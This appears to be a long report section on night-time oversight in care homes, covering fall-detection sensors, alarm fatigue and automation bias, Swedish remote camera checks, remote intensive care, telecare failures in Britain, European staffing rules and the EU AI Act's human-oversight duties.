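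A small design choice can cause many false alerts. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Post-Fall Lying Posture Using a Low-Resolution Infrared Sensor* describes a 2026 system that flagged every time a volunteer lay down for at least 20 seconds. It also gave about 100 false alerts per hour of other activity, mainly because it waited only a fifth of a second before confirming that someone was lying down. Waiting a few seconds longer would remove many of these alerts and would matter little to a resident who will wait minutes for a carer.

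### Do the alarms prevent falls?

Trials mostly suggest that fall-detection systems don't reduce falls. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of these systems in hospitals and care homes. Nine of the studies counted falls, and only one of those found a significant reduction, of 1.6 falls a month among people in American dementia units.

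Results for injuries are very uncertain. In a British hospital trial with about 1,800 patients, injurious falls were 60% more common with sensors, but the plausible range ran from 17% fewer to three times as many. An Australian hospital study found 44% fewer, with a plausible range from 83% fewer to 79% more. Sensors can also reveal falls that staff would have missed, which makes a home look worse. Still, these trials don't confirm the drop in night-time falls that economists linked to robots in Japanese homes.

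A pilot with no falls can be misleading too. *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* reports that 91 hospital patients had no falls from bed in 234 patient-days. Lee and colleagues put the usual hospital rate at 3 to 5 falls of any kind per 1,000 bed-days, so about one fall would be typical in that time.

The most likely reason for the weak results is that help arrives too late. *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system* describes this as a major concern with bed-exit alarms, since a patient can be out of bed before a nurse gets there. The hospital system in that study reacts when a patient first sits up, and lets the nurse ask them to wait. This may work for someone who understands the request, but a resident with dementia may get up anyway.

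If the average wait is six minutes, a bed-exit alert will rarely prevent a fall. It can still shorten the time a resident spends on the floor, a benefit that a count of falls doesn't include. In a home with few night carers, this is the more realistic reason to buy the sensor.

### After many false alarms

*Alarm fatigue* means that people who have heard many false alarms respond to alarms more slowly or not at all. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) demonstrated the effect with students who had to interrupt another task to respond. About nine in ten responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. Carers have far more at stake, so they will probably respond more often than the students did. But if 6% of alarms are real, a carer who finishes washing a resident before responding will usually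 find that the delay did no harm.

Intensive-care staff can receive far more alarms than they act on. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 alarms from patient monitors in 31 days, about one per occupied bed every 88 seconds. Staff acted on 5%. In another intensive-care study, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off 61% of alarms without dealing with the cause. After they received a training manual, the figure was still 53%. Some of those alarms needed no action, so 53% overstates the danger, but training alone didn't solve the problem.

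Care homes have far fewer alarms, and their staff still find ways to avoid them. Ali and Li found one call console muted and another covered with a file. *Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a 2019 review, lists alarm fatigue as the second most common barrier in the research. The most common was that alarms don't work against falls on their own.

Muting a console may be a sensible response to constant noise that also disturbs residents, but it is dangerous if the manager still counts the residents on that console as monitored.

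### When no alarm comes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine too much, accepting its output or its silence without checking. False alarms make people trust a machine too little, but a carer who ignores many of the alerts for this reason can still assume that everyone is safe when the phone is quiet.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out events but missed a few. When the aid missed an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid, although both groups had the same instruments.

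Being busy makes people more likely to miss a machine's failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked people to watch for failures in an automated system. They did well when this was their only task, but missed many failures when they had two other tasks and the automation was consistently reliable. A night carer nearly always has other tasks to do while monitoring machines.

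Another problem is that people with nothing to do but watch can miss more as time passes. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report an occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. This matters for anyone who watches camera pictures all night, including staff at a remote centre.

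In Kamo and colleagues' study, researchers who reviewed the video found that the camera had detected 53% of the falls, while staff had reported only 28%. After a software update, tested on different residents, the camera detected 68%. A carer who relied only on its phone alerts would still have missed about a third of the falls, so the camera is most useful in addition to rounds.

### The hardest cases with the least practice

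The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to the operator, including every situation they didn't foresee. The operator also has to take over when the automation fails, usually when conditions are abnormal and there is little time.

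To step in well, the operator of an automated plant needs more skill than someone who runs the plant by hand every day. But she gets less practice, because the machine does the routine work from which people learn. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators step in so rarely.

A carer who looks in on a resident several times a night learns how he normally breathes, sleeps and moves. If a sensor replaces these rounds, she may see him only when it sends an alert, and she then has to decide whether his breathing is unusual without knowing what is usual for him. Software that filters out the easy alerts leaves her with fewer to answer, but those that remain are the hardest to judge.

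Some recent evidence from medicine suggests that using AI can erode doctors' skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

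Night carers may not lose skill in the same way, since they still wash residents, turn them and talk to them. The risk is greatest for tasks the machine takes over completely. Bainbridge suggested regular hands-on work and simulator practice. In a care home, that could mean keeping some in-person rounds, having night staff work occasional day shifts, and rehearsing what to do when a lift stops halfway or the alert system fails.

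### What to measure before cutting staff

A single home has too few falls to judge its staffing by them, but with nine alerts an hour it collects about 1,260 response times in two weeks of ten-hour nights. Before it removes anyone from the night shift, it should measure:

1. The time from each alert to a carer's arrival, hour by hour. The home should set a limit for each kind of alert and count how many responses exceed it, because an average for the whole night hides the worst hour.
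2. Everything else the carers do, including planned care, record-keeping and jobs that need two people. Adding this to the time spent on alerts gives the true workload.
3. The share of alerts that were real, and the share that needed a carer at once.
4. Events that produced no alert. Staff can compare the sensor log with what they find on rounds, so rounds have to continue during the test.
5. How long a dead sensor goes unnoticed. A manager can unplug one in an empty room, without warning the night staff, and see when somebody reports it.

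The manager can then replay the log with one carer fewer. Starting with the first alert of a real night, she assigns each job to the next free carer and works out how long each resident would have waited. The replay puts nobody at risk, and it includes the clusters and two-person jobs that the simple formula leaves out. It can't account for tiredness or distraction, so real waits would probably be longer. If the replayed waits already exceed the home's limits, the manager has no reason to try the smaller team on residents.

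## Can oversight be done from outside the building?

A remote centre can take alerts from many homes at once, so its operators share work as two night carers on one floor do. It can also hire people a care home can't, such as a nurse who can no longer lift because of a bad back. The table applies the five steps of oversight to an operator in another town.

| Step | What the operator can do | What she needs on site |
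|---|---|---|
| Notice | Receive alerts, or look through a camera at set times | A working device, power and a connection |
| Interpret | See whether someone is in bed or on the floor, and read her notes | Somebody to touch her, or instruments to examine her |
| Decide | Choose whom to send, and to which person first | Up-to-date information on who is free |
| Reach the person | Nothing, unless a capable machine is already there | A carer, a neighbour or a robot |
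| Act | Talk to her, halt a machine or call an ambulance | Somebody to lift, wash or steady her |

### Looking in by camera

Swedish home care has used remote operators at night since September 2011, when Gothenburg, Järfälla and Varberg began a trial with webcams. FoU i Väst/GR, a regional research unit that helped evaluate the trial, reported good experiences among users, relatives and staff. Use has grown slowly, from 382 home-care users with a night camera in 2016 to 4,382 in 2025, although about 80% of municipalities now offer one (Ellegård and Persson, *Välfärdsteknik i äldreomsorgen*, 2026).

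*Trygghetskamera*, an information page from Lerums kommun, describes a camera service for people who need reassurance at night but no physical help. A technician installs the camera, and at an agreed time an operator opens the picture, checks that all is well and closes it. The camera isn't an AI carer, because the operator makes all the judgments, but the same operators could also receive alerts from an AI carer.

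The most detailed account of remote checks is *Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a case study of three municipalities by Socialstyrelsen, Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare. If a remote operator sees an empty bed, they look again later, because the person may be in the toilet. Two of the municipalities wait about thirty minutes before the second look, and the third waits ten. If the operator still can't see the person, the night patrol, a mobile home-care team, drives out.

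Nobody is watching between scheduled checks. If a woman falls in her bathroom just after a check at midnight and the next is at four, she may lie there for four hours, plus the waiting time and the drive. *Hva er effekten av digitalt tilsyn for eldre med funksjonsnedsettelse*, a research review by Norway's public health institute (FHI), describes systems that instead alert staff when somebody sits up in bed or calls for help. Norwegian staff with a camera can then look before deciding whether to go. Where most alarms are false, this is a better use of a remote operator than scheduled checks, because one look may save a carer a trip.

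The three Swedish municipalities each assigned the video checks to different people. In one, the night patrol does them on its own phones, which saves driving but adds no overseers. Another uses night staff in a care home. They have a steadier connection than the patrol and are less likely to miss a check because of an emergency on the road, but they know the people they are checking on less well, and care homes are short of night staff. Only the third municipality, which pays an outside firm, brought in extra people.

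### How many people can one operator cover?

Socialstyrelsen's figures for 2024, many of them estimates by the municipalities, allow a rough answer.

| | Municipality A | Municipality B | Municipality C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a camera | 11 | 66 | 26 |
| Looks per person per night | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Time per look | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| Total looking time per night | 11 minutes | 4.4 hours | 16 minutes |
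| Trips by the night patrol per month | 1.1 | 39.6 | 78 |
| Looks that led to a trip | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

An operator who checks on 100 people by camera twice a night, for two minutes each time, is busy for two-thirds of a ten-hour shift. In municipalities B and C, people without cameras get an average of 1.5 visits a night. Socialstyrelsen's costings for municipality C imply that each visit takes 35 minutes including travel, so 100 people would need almost nine patrols. The agency probably overestimated the travel, since most people live closer to town than it assumed and patrols drive from one home to the next, but the saving is still large.

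The operator still needs a patrol to send. At municipality B's rate, her 100 people would need two trips a night and, by the simple queue formula, would wait an average of five minutes for a single patrol to become free. At municipality C's rate, they would need ten trips and wait an average of 49 minutes. The drive and any other work the patrol has would add to these waits.

How often staff are called out therefore matters more than how quickly operators do each check. Socialstyrelsen suggests that the call-out rate depends partly on connections and equipment and partly on how long operators wait before raising the alarm. Staff in the municipality with the ten-minute limit described unnecessary trips to people who had only left their beds briefly. A thirty-minute limit avoids many of those trips, but someone who has fallen waits twenty minutes longer.

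### Sleep, falls and cost

Better sleep is the benefit people mention most consistently. Socialstyrelsen's interviewees described patrols waking people who then couldn't get back to sleep, and none reported that a camera had made sleep worse. *Videotilsyn kan være afgørende for god pleje af ældre*, a summary by the Danish social research centre VIVE, reports similar experiences among staff in Danish care institutions. But an unexpected visit can be more frightening for someone used to a camera. One patrol described people who lay still and pretended to be asleep, and later said they had been terrified.

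The evidence on falls is less encouraging and doesn't suggest that cameras prevent many of them. Ellegård and Persson compared changes in 282 municipalities between 2016 and 2023, using an index of four technologies that included night cameras. Hospital-treated falls rose more in the municipalities that used the most technology than in those that used the least. The difference was about 0.5 per 100 people aged 80 or over, against a usual rate of about ten, and could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to one. The technology may have revealed falls that nobody would have reported before. But falls that led to hospital admission, which are harder to miss, also declined less among the heaviest users. This second result weakened when the researchers changed their method.

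Estimates of the effect on costs differ. Socialstyrelsen calculated that cameras had cut municipality B's yearly cost per person with night supervision from about 335,000 to 148,000 kronor. It assumed that each camera replaced whole visits by two people, which it accepts overstates the saving. Ellegård and Persson found no clear difference in total home-care costs. Costs rose 2% more among the heaviest users of technology than among the lightest, but the margin of error runs from about 6% less to 10% more.

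Both results can be true, because the municipalities mostly used the freed time to help more people with the same staff. None described clear staff cuts, and managers said the cameras had helped them avoid hiring. This helps a service that can't find staff, even if its budget doesn't shrink. But helping more people also uses up the spare staff who could make the visits if the cameras failed.

Buying camera checks from outside costs little. In a trial with two users, Askersunds kommun (2023) paid 695 kronor a month for each camera and 10 kronor for each check, or about 1,300 kronor a month for a user with two checks a night.

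Controlled research adds little. *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations* (Richardson et al., 2021) found only five usable studies, which had serious weaknesses and showed few signs of an effect on falls or staff workload. FHI has very low confidence in the results it reviewed because the studies were small and had flawed methods.

### Who agrees to be watched?

Swedish municipalities limit what the operator can see and hear. Under Herrljunga kommun's rules (2021), the camera has no sound, stores no pictures and stays locked outside the agreed times. The operator can't speak through it either, so she can't ask a woman sitting on the edge of her bed whether she feels ill. Ljusnarsbergs kommun, which tested cameras inside a care home, logged who looked and when, every time. Such a log matters even more in a remote centre, where one operator may look into a hundred strangers' bedrooms.

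The person being supervised must agree to the camera. In Herrljunga, relatives, guardians and doctors can't consent for her. Finding willing people can be hard. Karlskoga kommun wanted five for its pilot but got one. Under *Rutin för nattillsyn via kamera i ordinärt boende* (Aronsson, 2021), the camera became Söderköping's standard form of night supervision in December 2021, and an assessor would consider a visit in person if somebody refused. People can still say no, but many may accept whatever the municipality offers first.

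Consent is most doubtful for people with dementia. All three municipalities in Socialstyrelsen's study accept them for camera supervision. Some unplugged the camera or hung blankets over it, which staff took as a sign that they no longer wanted it. A relative of one user doubted that the user had understood enough to consent. A visitor at the door is easier to understand and send away than a camera. One municipality bought cameras that face the ceiling and turn down only during a check, because some men had hung their caps on the old ones to avoid being watched all the time.

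A camera that is always on would catch more falls but intrude much more on privacy. In 2020 Sweden's privacy authority found no legal basis for a camera that had run day and night for a year outside a disabled person's bedroom, according to guidance from SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions. A sensor that opens the camera only after an alert is a reasonable compromise, since it detects falls between the agreed times without letting an operator watch all night.

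### What remote intensive care can teach care homes

Hospitals have studied remote oversight much more thoroughly. In remote intensive care, doctors and nurses in a distant centre follow patients' monitors and records, look in by camera and advise the staff there. One remote nurse typically covers about 30 to 50 patients, while a bedside nurse usually has one or two.

Two large studies in the medical journal *JAMA* reached different results. Lilly and colleagues (2011) followed 6,290 patients in seven American intensive care units, where the share who died in hospital fell from 13.6% to 11.8% after remote care began. The hospital had also reorganised its work, and the remote team checked that staff followed good practice, so the drop can't all be attributed to the cameras. Thomas and colleagues (2009) found no clear effect on deaths among 4,142 patients in six units. Local doctors had given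 the remote team full authority to treat only about a third of those patients. For the rest, the team could step in only when a life was in danger.

Pereira and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with about 17,000 patients in 30 Brazilian units. In half of the units, specialists joined daily rounds by video. Patients in those units stayed an average of 8.1 days, compared with 7.1 in the others, though the difference could be due to chance. They were no less likely to die. The trial tested daily advice rather than continuous monitoring, so it doesn't contradict Lilly and colleagues, but it shows that expert advice alone may change little.

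On ordinary wards, remote nurses handle admission interviews, discharge instructions and other work that can be done by talking. Hospitals also employ remote "sitters", who often watch a dozen or so patients at risk of falling, ask them over a loudspeaker to stay in bed, and call the ward if they don't. Most of the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons at single hospitals.

These results are a poor guide to a care home at night. Monitors measure an intensive-care patient's condition continuously, and somebody is seconds away when the remote nurse raises the alarm. The hospitals also added remote staff to a full bedside team. A care home that replaced one of its two night carers with a remote centre would be doing something none of the three *JAMA* studies tested.

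### Operating a robot from elsewhere

A distant operator could do physical tasks through a robot in the building. The robot would need to be far more capable than those now in daily use, and her connection to it would limit what she could do.

In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (1963), Sheridan and Ferrell found that people working a remote arm with a delay moved it a little, waited to see the result and then moved it again. Xu and colleagues (2014) tested delays on a robotic-surgery simulator and found that performance got worse as delays grew. They judged delays of up to about 0.2 seconds to be ideal. Moving and waiting is slow but safe for picking up a cup, but a resident who loses her balance could fall before the operator sees the result of the last movement. A robot that supports her weight must therefore control its own force and balance, while the operator chooses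 the task and tells it when to start.

The connection can also fail completely. A robot carrying towels can stop in the corridor, but one holding a resident halfway out of a chair can't simply stop or let go.

One operator can oversee many robots when their mistakes do little harm. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that workers in Manila each watched about 50 robots stocking shelves in Japanese convenience stores, and took control in about 4% of cases, for instance when a robot dropped something. A dropped bottle can stay on the floor until an operator is free. In care, demonstrations such as Enactic's laundry-folding robot have needed one operator per robot.

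Under Olsen and Goodrich's fan-out formula, physical care would quickly reduce the number of robots one operator can run. If a robot fetches and tidies alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, one person can run at most ten robots (27 ÷ 3 + 1). If it also helps a resident to the toilet under direct control, and this takes 15 minutes of every hour, the limit falls to four (45 ÷ 15 + 1). Residents tend to need the toilet at similar times in the morning, so even four may be too many.

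### The British alarms that went silent

About 1.8 million people in Britain rely on telecare, typically a pendant or wristband with a button. Pressing the button makes a base unit dial a monitoring centre, where an operator talks to the person through a loudspeaker and calls a relative, a response team or an ambulance. Older units send coded tones down an analogue telephone line to identify the caller.

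Phone companies have been replacing analogue lines with digital ones, which carry calls over broadband, and this can stop an old alarm from working. Digital equipment may distort or delay the tones so that the centre can't decode them. The alarm may still be plugged into the old wall socket, which goes dead when the service moves to the router. A router also stops in a power cut unless it has a battery, whereas a copper line carried power from the telephone exchange.

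In each case, the person may not find out that her alarm doesn't work until she presses the button. The monitoring centre can't detect the fault from a lack of calls, because people who are well don't call either. Responsibility was also split between the phone company, which often didn't know that the customer had an alarm, and the council or telecare provider, which often didn't know when the line would be switched.

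In late 2023 Virgin Media reported serious incidents involving telecare customers to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which opened an investigation. News reports linked the failures to the deaths of two customers. That December, the government got the large phone companies to sign a charter. They agreed to pause forced switches, to move telecare users only after someone had confirmed that the alarm worked, and to provide backup power beyond Ofcom's one-hour minimum. In 2024 BT moved the final shutdown of the old network from the end of 2025 to January 2027, and in 2025 the government published a national action plan for telecare.

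Ofcom fined Virgin Media £23.8 million in December 2025. It found that the company had failed to identify and record telecare customers properly, and had disconnected some who didn't respond to its messages about the switch, despite knowing the risks.

The best technical remedy is an alarm that contacts the centre automatically at short intervals, so that a missed contact counts as an alert. Many digital alarms can do this. But the centre has to send somebody to check when a contact is missed, and a network failure can produce hundreds of missed contacts at once.

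Sweden's night cameras have the same weakness. All three municipalities in Socialstyrelsen's study had seen many or all of their cameras fail at once, for example in a power cut, and none had technical support in the evenings or at weekends. Some staff said they couldn't make all the visits in person if the cameras failed, and had little or no chance of calling in extra people at night. In the earlier example, an operator and one patrol look after 100 people. Without working cameras, those people would need almost nine patrols, but only one would be on duty.

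### When sharing overseers adds capacity

Remote oversight helps most when many alerts need a judgement but no visit. In the home with sixty residents, 18 alerts an hour and two night carers, the average wait is 2.25 minutes. If a remote operator could look into the rooms and correctly dismiss two-thirds of the alerts, the average wait would drop to about 10 seconds, and both carers would have much more time for planned care.

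If the manager removes one carer instead, the other has six alerts an hour and the average wait is about 2.7 minutes, hardly longer than before, so by this measure the remote centre has replaced a carer. But the remaining carer has nobody to help turn a heavy resident, and if two residents fall at the same time, one has to wait because the operator can't help in person. If the connection fails, all 18 alerts go to the one carer, who can't keep up with them.

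The gain from remote oversight also depends on which workers are scarce. Germany has many applicants for untrained care jobs but too few nurses. A remote nurse there could tell a helper at the bedside what to check and whether to call an ambulance, so one nurse could serve several homes. In Japan, where even untrained carers are scarce, a remote nurse may only add to the rooms that one carer has to visit.

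Long drives make each avoided home-care visit more valuable, and municipality B, which had the longest distances, saved the most time. But the people who live farthest out also wait longest for help when a camera check shows that something is wrong. Two of the three municipalities had connection problems, mainly in their outlying areas, so a camera is most likely to fail where staff would have to drive farthest to visit instead.

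## What do European rules require of staffing and of human overseers?

The European Union has no common staffing rule for care homes. Each country decides how many carers a home needs, and in Germany the sixteen states make much of that decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems. A home can comply with both the staffing rules and the AI Act and still have nobody free to respond when an alarm sounds.

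### Staffing in Germany, Finland and England

Germany's national staffing formula caps the number of staff a care home may charge for. Each resident adds a fixed fraction of a nurse, of an assistant with at least a year's training and of an untrained helper to the cap, depending on the resident's care grade, from 1 (lightest) to 5. A grade 2 resident adds about 0.10 of a nurse, and a grade 5 resident about 0.38. Parliament ordered work on a formula in 2015 and researchers delivered their results in 2020, according to Deutscher Pflegerat (2026). Homes have been able to use the formula since July 2023.

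Minimum staffing levels in Germany still differ from state to state. The federal government wants a single national minimum and has published non-binding targets for it of 75% of the ceiling for assistants and 80% for nurses and helpers. The Bundesregierung's *Bericht über die Umsetzung und Weiterentwicklung des wissenschaftlich fundierten Personalbemessungsverfahrens* (2026) checked 3,918 agreements between care homes and their funders against these targets. Only 36% of the agreements used the formula's three staff groups. Of those, 78% met the target for nurses and 55% met the target for assistants.

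The government concluded that it could not introduce a national staffing minimum or raise the ceiling for now, because homes couldn't find the staff. Even ten model homes with privileged funding filled only some of their extra posts. The government also worries that a binding minimum could reduce the number of available places. That concern is fair, but acting on it ties the staffing rule to the labour market, so the law guarantees the least staffing where carers are hardest to find.

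Finland sets a minimum staffing level for round-the-clock housing for older people, which it lowered in January 2025 from 0.65 care workers per resident to 0.6. The rule counts only people actually at work, averaged over three weeks.

England sets no staffing ratio for care homes. Its 2014 care regulations require "sufficient numbers" of qualified and competent staff, and the inspectorate, the Care Quality Commission, judges whether a home has enough.

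The table applies these rules to the sixty-resident home, using a forty-hour week throughout. The German figures are based on 12 residents in grade 2, 21 in grade 3, 18 in grade 4 and 9 in grade 5.

| Rule | Full-time equivalents for 60 residents | Average number present |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, basic rule | 20 | 4.8 |
| Germany, non-binding target | 22.1 | 5.3 |
| Germany, funding ceiling | 28.0 | 6.7 |
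| Finland, minimum | 36 | 8.6 |
| England | No number | No number |

Leave and illness reduce the Japanese and German figures but not the Finnish one, so the real gap is wider.

German rules require fewer night staff than Japan's. Bavaria expects one night worker for every 30 to 40 residents, and Baden-Württemberg expects one for up to 45. Several other states require only that a nurse be present. A German home with 40 residents can therefore have one person on duty all night without any sensors, while a conventional Japanese special nursing home of that size needs at least 1.6 night workers even with a sensor for every resident. Where German states raised night staffing, homes mostly took the extra hours from the day shift, because both shifts share one overall staffing allowance.

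None of the three European countries appears to have a rule like Japan's, under which using sensors reduces the required number of staff by a set amount. An English manager can still argue that sensors make a smaller night team sufficient, and an inspector may agree. Inspectors can take account of the building and the residents, but they have no required staffing level to check against, and a bad judgement may be discovered only after someone is hurt.

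In Germany, technology could affect staffing levels through the staffing formula. The government had researchers recalibrate it to allow for possible efficiency gains, especially from digital tools. The health ministry's preferred version would give an average home slightly fewer nurses. That version also changes who does which tasks and leaves out some housekeeping, so machines can't account for the whole reduction. The effect of technology is less visible than in Japan because the staffing allowance can fall without any individual home having to show that its own machines save time.

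### When is a care machine high-risk?

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems that it classes as *high-risk*. A care machine can enter that class by two routes.

The first route to high-risk classification is through product safety law. It has two conditions, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. The AI must be a regulated product or a *safety component* of one, meaning a part that is supposed to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger someone. The product must also need a *third-party assessment*, a check by an outside body before sale. Monitoring software will often meet the first condition, because failure includes missing an event as well as raising a false alarm. Many care machines do not meet the second, because their makers are allowed to do the assessment themselves.

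Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, makers certify ordinary Class I devices themselves. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that these devices fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Software that monitors bodily processes is at least Class IIa, and is Class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger. Both classes need an outside check.

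The maker's stated purpose largely determines which rules apply. A mattress sensor is probably high-risk if it is sold for medical monitoring of breathing, but it may not be a medical device if it is sold only to tell staff that someone has left her bed. If that second sensor is wireless, it falls under the EU's radio equipment rules, but those let makers assess safety themselves. Makers therefore have a reason to avoid claiming a medical purpose, although a carer may depend on the alert just as much in either case.

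Robots that aren't medical devices usually count as machinery. When a care robot needs an outside check, it is usually because a safety function relies on machine learning, such as recognising a person and stopping. The law refers to "self-evolving behaviour", so it is arguable whether the rule covers software that stops learning before it goes on sale.

The second route is a list of sensitive uses. It includes recognising emotions from faces, voices and other bodily data, so a companion robot that guesses a resident's mood from her expression can be high-risk. The list also includes software that ranks emergency calls, which might apply to systems in some alarm centres. For some listed uses, makers can avoid the high-risk classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk.

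| Machine | Likely legal treatment | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| AI monitor of vital signs, sold for medical use | Medical device, Class IIa or IIb | Yes |
| Wireless bed-exit sensor with no medical purpose | Radio equipment; maker assesses safety | Probably not |
| Motorised lift for residents | Usually a Class I medical device | Usually not |
| Delivery robot that uses machine learning to avoid people | Machinery needing an outside check | Probably |
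| Companion robot that infers emotions from faces | Listed use | Usually |
| Companion robot or chat program without this function | No high-risk category | Usually not |

Makers of conversational systems outside the high-risk class must still ensure that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It may be obvious to someone with dementia at first, but not for long.

### What makers and homes must do

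Article 14 of the AI Act covers the maker's side. A high-risk system must be one that people can oversee effectively while it is in use. In the European Commission's *Article 14*, from its online edition of the amended Act, the maker has to enable the overseer, as far as appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
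- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities are more useful against wrong actions than missing ones, because a carer can dismiss a false alert but can't override one that never came. For missing alerts, the duty to help her detect faults matters most, and a monitor that clearly showed when a sensor had failed would do much to meet it. Stopping a monitor also differs from stopping a robot, because a stopped monitor is no longer watching anybody, so it has to warn staff when it stops.

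The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the organisation that uses the system, such as the company or municipality running a care home. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Before introducing the system, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and report the problem.

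Neither article sets a number of overseers or a response time, and Article 26 leaves the home free to organise its own resources. One trained carer with authority to override the system could oversee it for sixty residents, and the home might still formally comply.

That reading can be challenged, because oversight has to be "effective" and the overseer must have the "necessary support". A carer who regularly can't leave one bedside for ten minutes arguably has too little support to oversee anything, however good her training. This interpretation is reasonable, but no court can test it until the duties apply.

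A numerical limit could also come from the maker's instructions. If the manual for a monitor allows no more than thirty beds per carer, or requires someone to reach the resident within five minutes, a home that ignores the limit breaches Article 26. Such a limit protects the maker if something goes wrong, but it makes the product harder to sell to homes that are buying it because they lack staff.

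### Later dates, and a different path for machinery

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties for listed uses, including emotion recognition, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for medical devices and other products on 2 August 2028.

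If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. This exemption lasts until the design changes significantly. A private care home could therefore buy a new unit of a 2027 monitor in 2031 and have no Article 26 duties for it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, so the exemption may end sooner for municipal homes than for private ones.

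Homes already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use, including ordinary AI systems. The amendment adds that they needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The July amendment also took machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The original Act would have applied Articles 14 and 26 directly to a high-risk robot. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

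*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the amendment, argues that the protection has moved rather than disappeared. This is true of makers' duties. The Commission has to carry over the requirements on oversight, logs, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but it doesn't have to carry over Article 26. A home that uses a high-risk delivery robot will therefore have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent overseer, even though the robot's maker will have to make oversight possible. General workplace law will still require employers to train staff in using equipment, but its main purpose is to protect workers.

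Medical devices remain in the main regime, but a Commission proposal from December 2025 would move them out in much the same way. If the proposal became law unchanged, Article 26 would cover few of the machines that care homes use.

### Supervision and safe stopping in product law

Product safety law is older than the AI Act and more specific about machines. The Medical Device Regulation requires devices that monitor a patient's clinical condition to have an alarm for situations that could lead to death or serious deterioration. Makers must also consider who will use the device, with what training and in what surroundings. These rules don't require anyone to be free to answer the alarm.

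The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to describing an overseer. It covers mobile machines that work without constant human control, which would include many delivery robots. Such a machine must have a *supervisory function*, a remote link that lets a person receive information and stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to a danger that needs intervention, and it must not be able to run if the supervisory function is switched off.

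This would prevent a home from running a robot with the link switched off. The home could still leave the tablet in an empty office, because the robot can operate without anyone looking at the screen. The regulation also sets no limit on how many machines one supervisor may have.

Under the regulation, a loss of power or network connection must not create a danger, and a machine must not drop what it is holding.

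ISO 13482, an international safety standard from 2014, covers *personal care robots*, including ones that fetch things, help people move, or carry people, but excludes medical devices. Designers who follow it assess each hazard and provide an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and protective stops, which the robot can trigger itself. The standard defines a safe state as one in which the robot presents no impending hazard. A draft revision widens the scope to service robots generally. The standard is voluntary and, like the regulations, concerns the robot's design, so it doesn't set how many carers a home has on the night shift.

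### One nurse and an unanswered alarm

Suppose that in 2029 a care home in Baden-Württemberg has 40 residents and one nurse on duty at night. Each resident has a new Class IIb monitor that uses AI to detect dangerous changes in breathing. At 3:10 a.m. one monitor sends a correct alert about the woman in room 12. The nurse is in room 4, holding a man who would fall if she let go. When she reaches room 12 eleven minutes later, the woman has died.

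The monitor's maker isn't in breach merely because nobody came, since the monitor raised the alarm as the law requires. But the maker sold it to care homes and should have known that many have only one worker at night. If an unanswered alert didn't pass to a second person or an outside centre, the family could argue that the design was defective. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the family would have to prove that the monitor was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the maker was careless.

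The home faces the greatest legal risk of the three. If the manual required a second person or a faster response, the home breached Article 26. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that, after an accident, it will matter whether the overseer followed the maker's instructions. If the manual required neither, a regulator would have to rely on the untested argument about "necessary support". The home met the state's night ratio, so it probably didn't break the staffing rules.

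An operator that meets the ratio may still be liable for damages. A 2023 guide by the Sozialministerium Baden-Württemberg describes the operator's duty under the German civil code to organise medical care so that only qualified people carry it out. The family would argue that organising care properly also means having somebody free to answer a breathing alarm.

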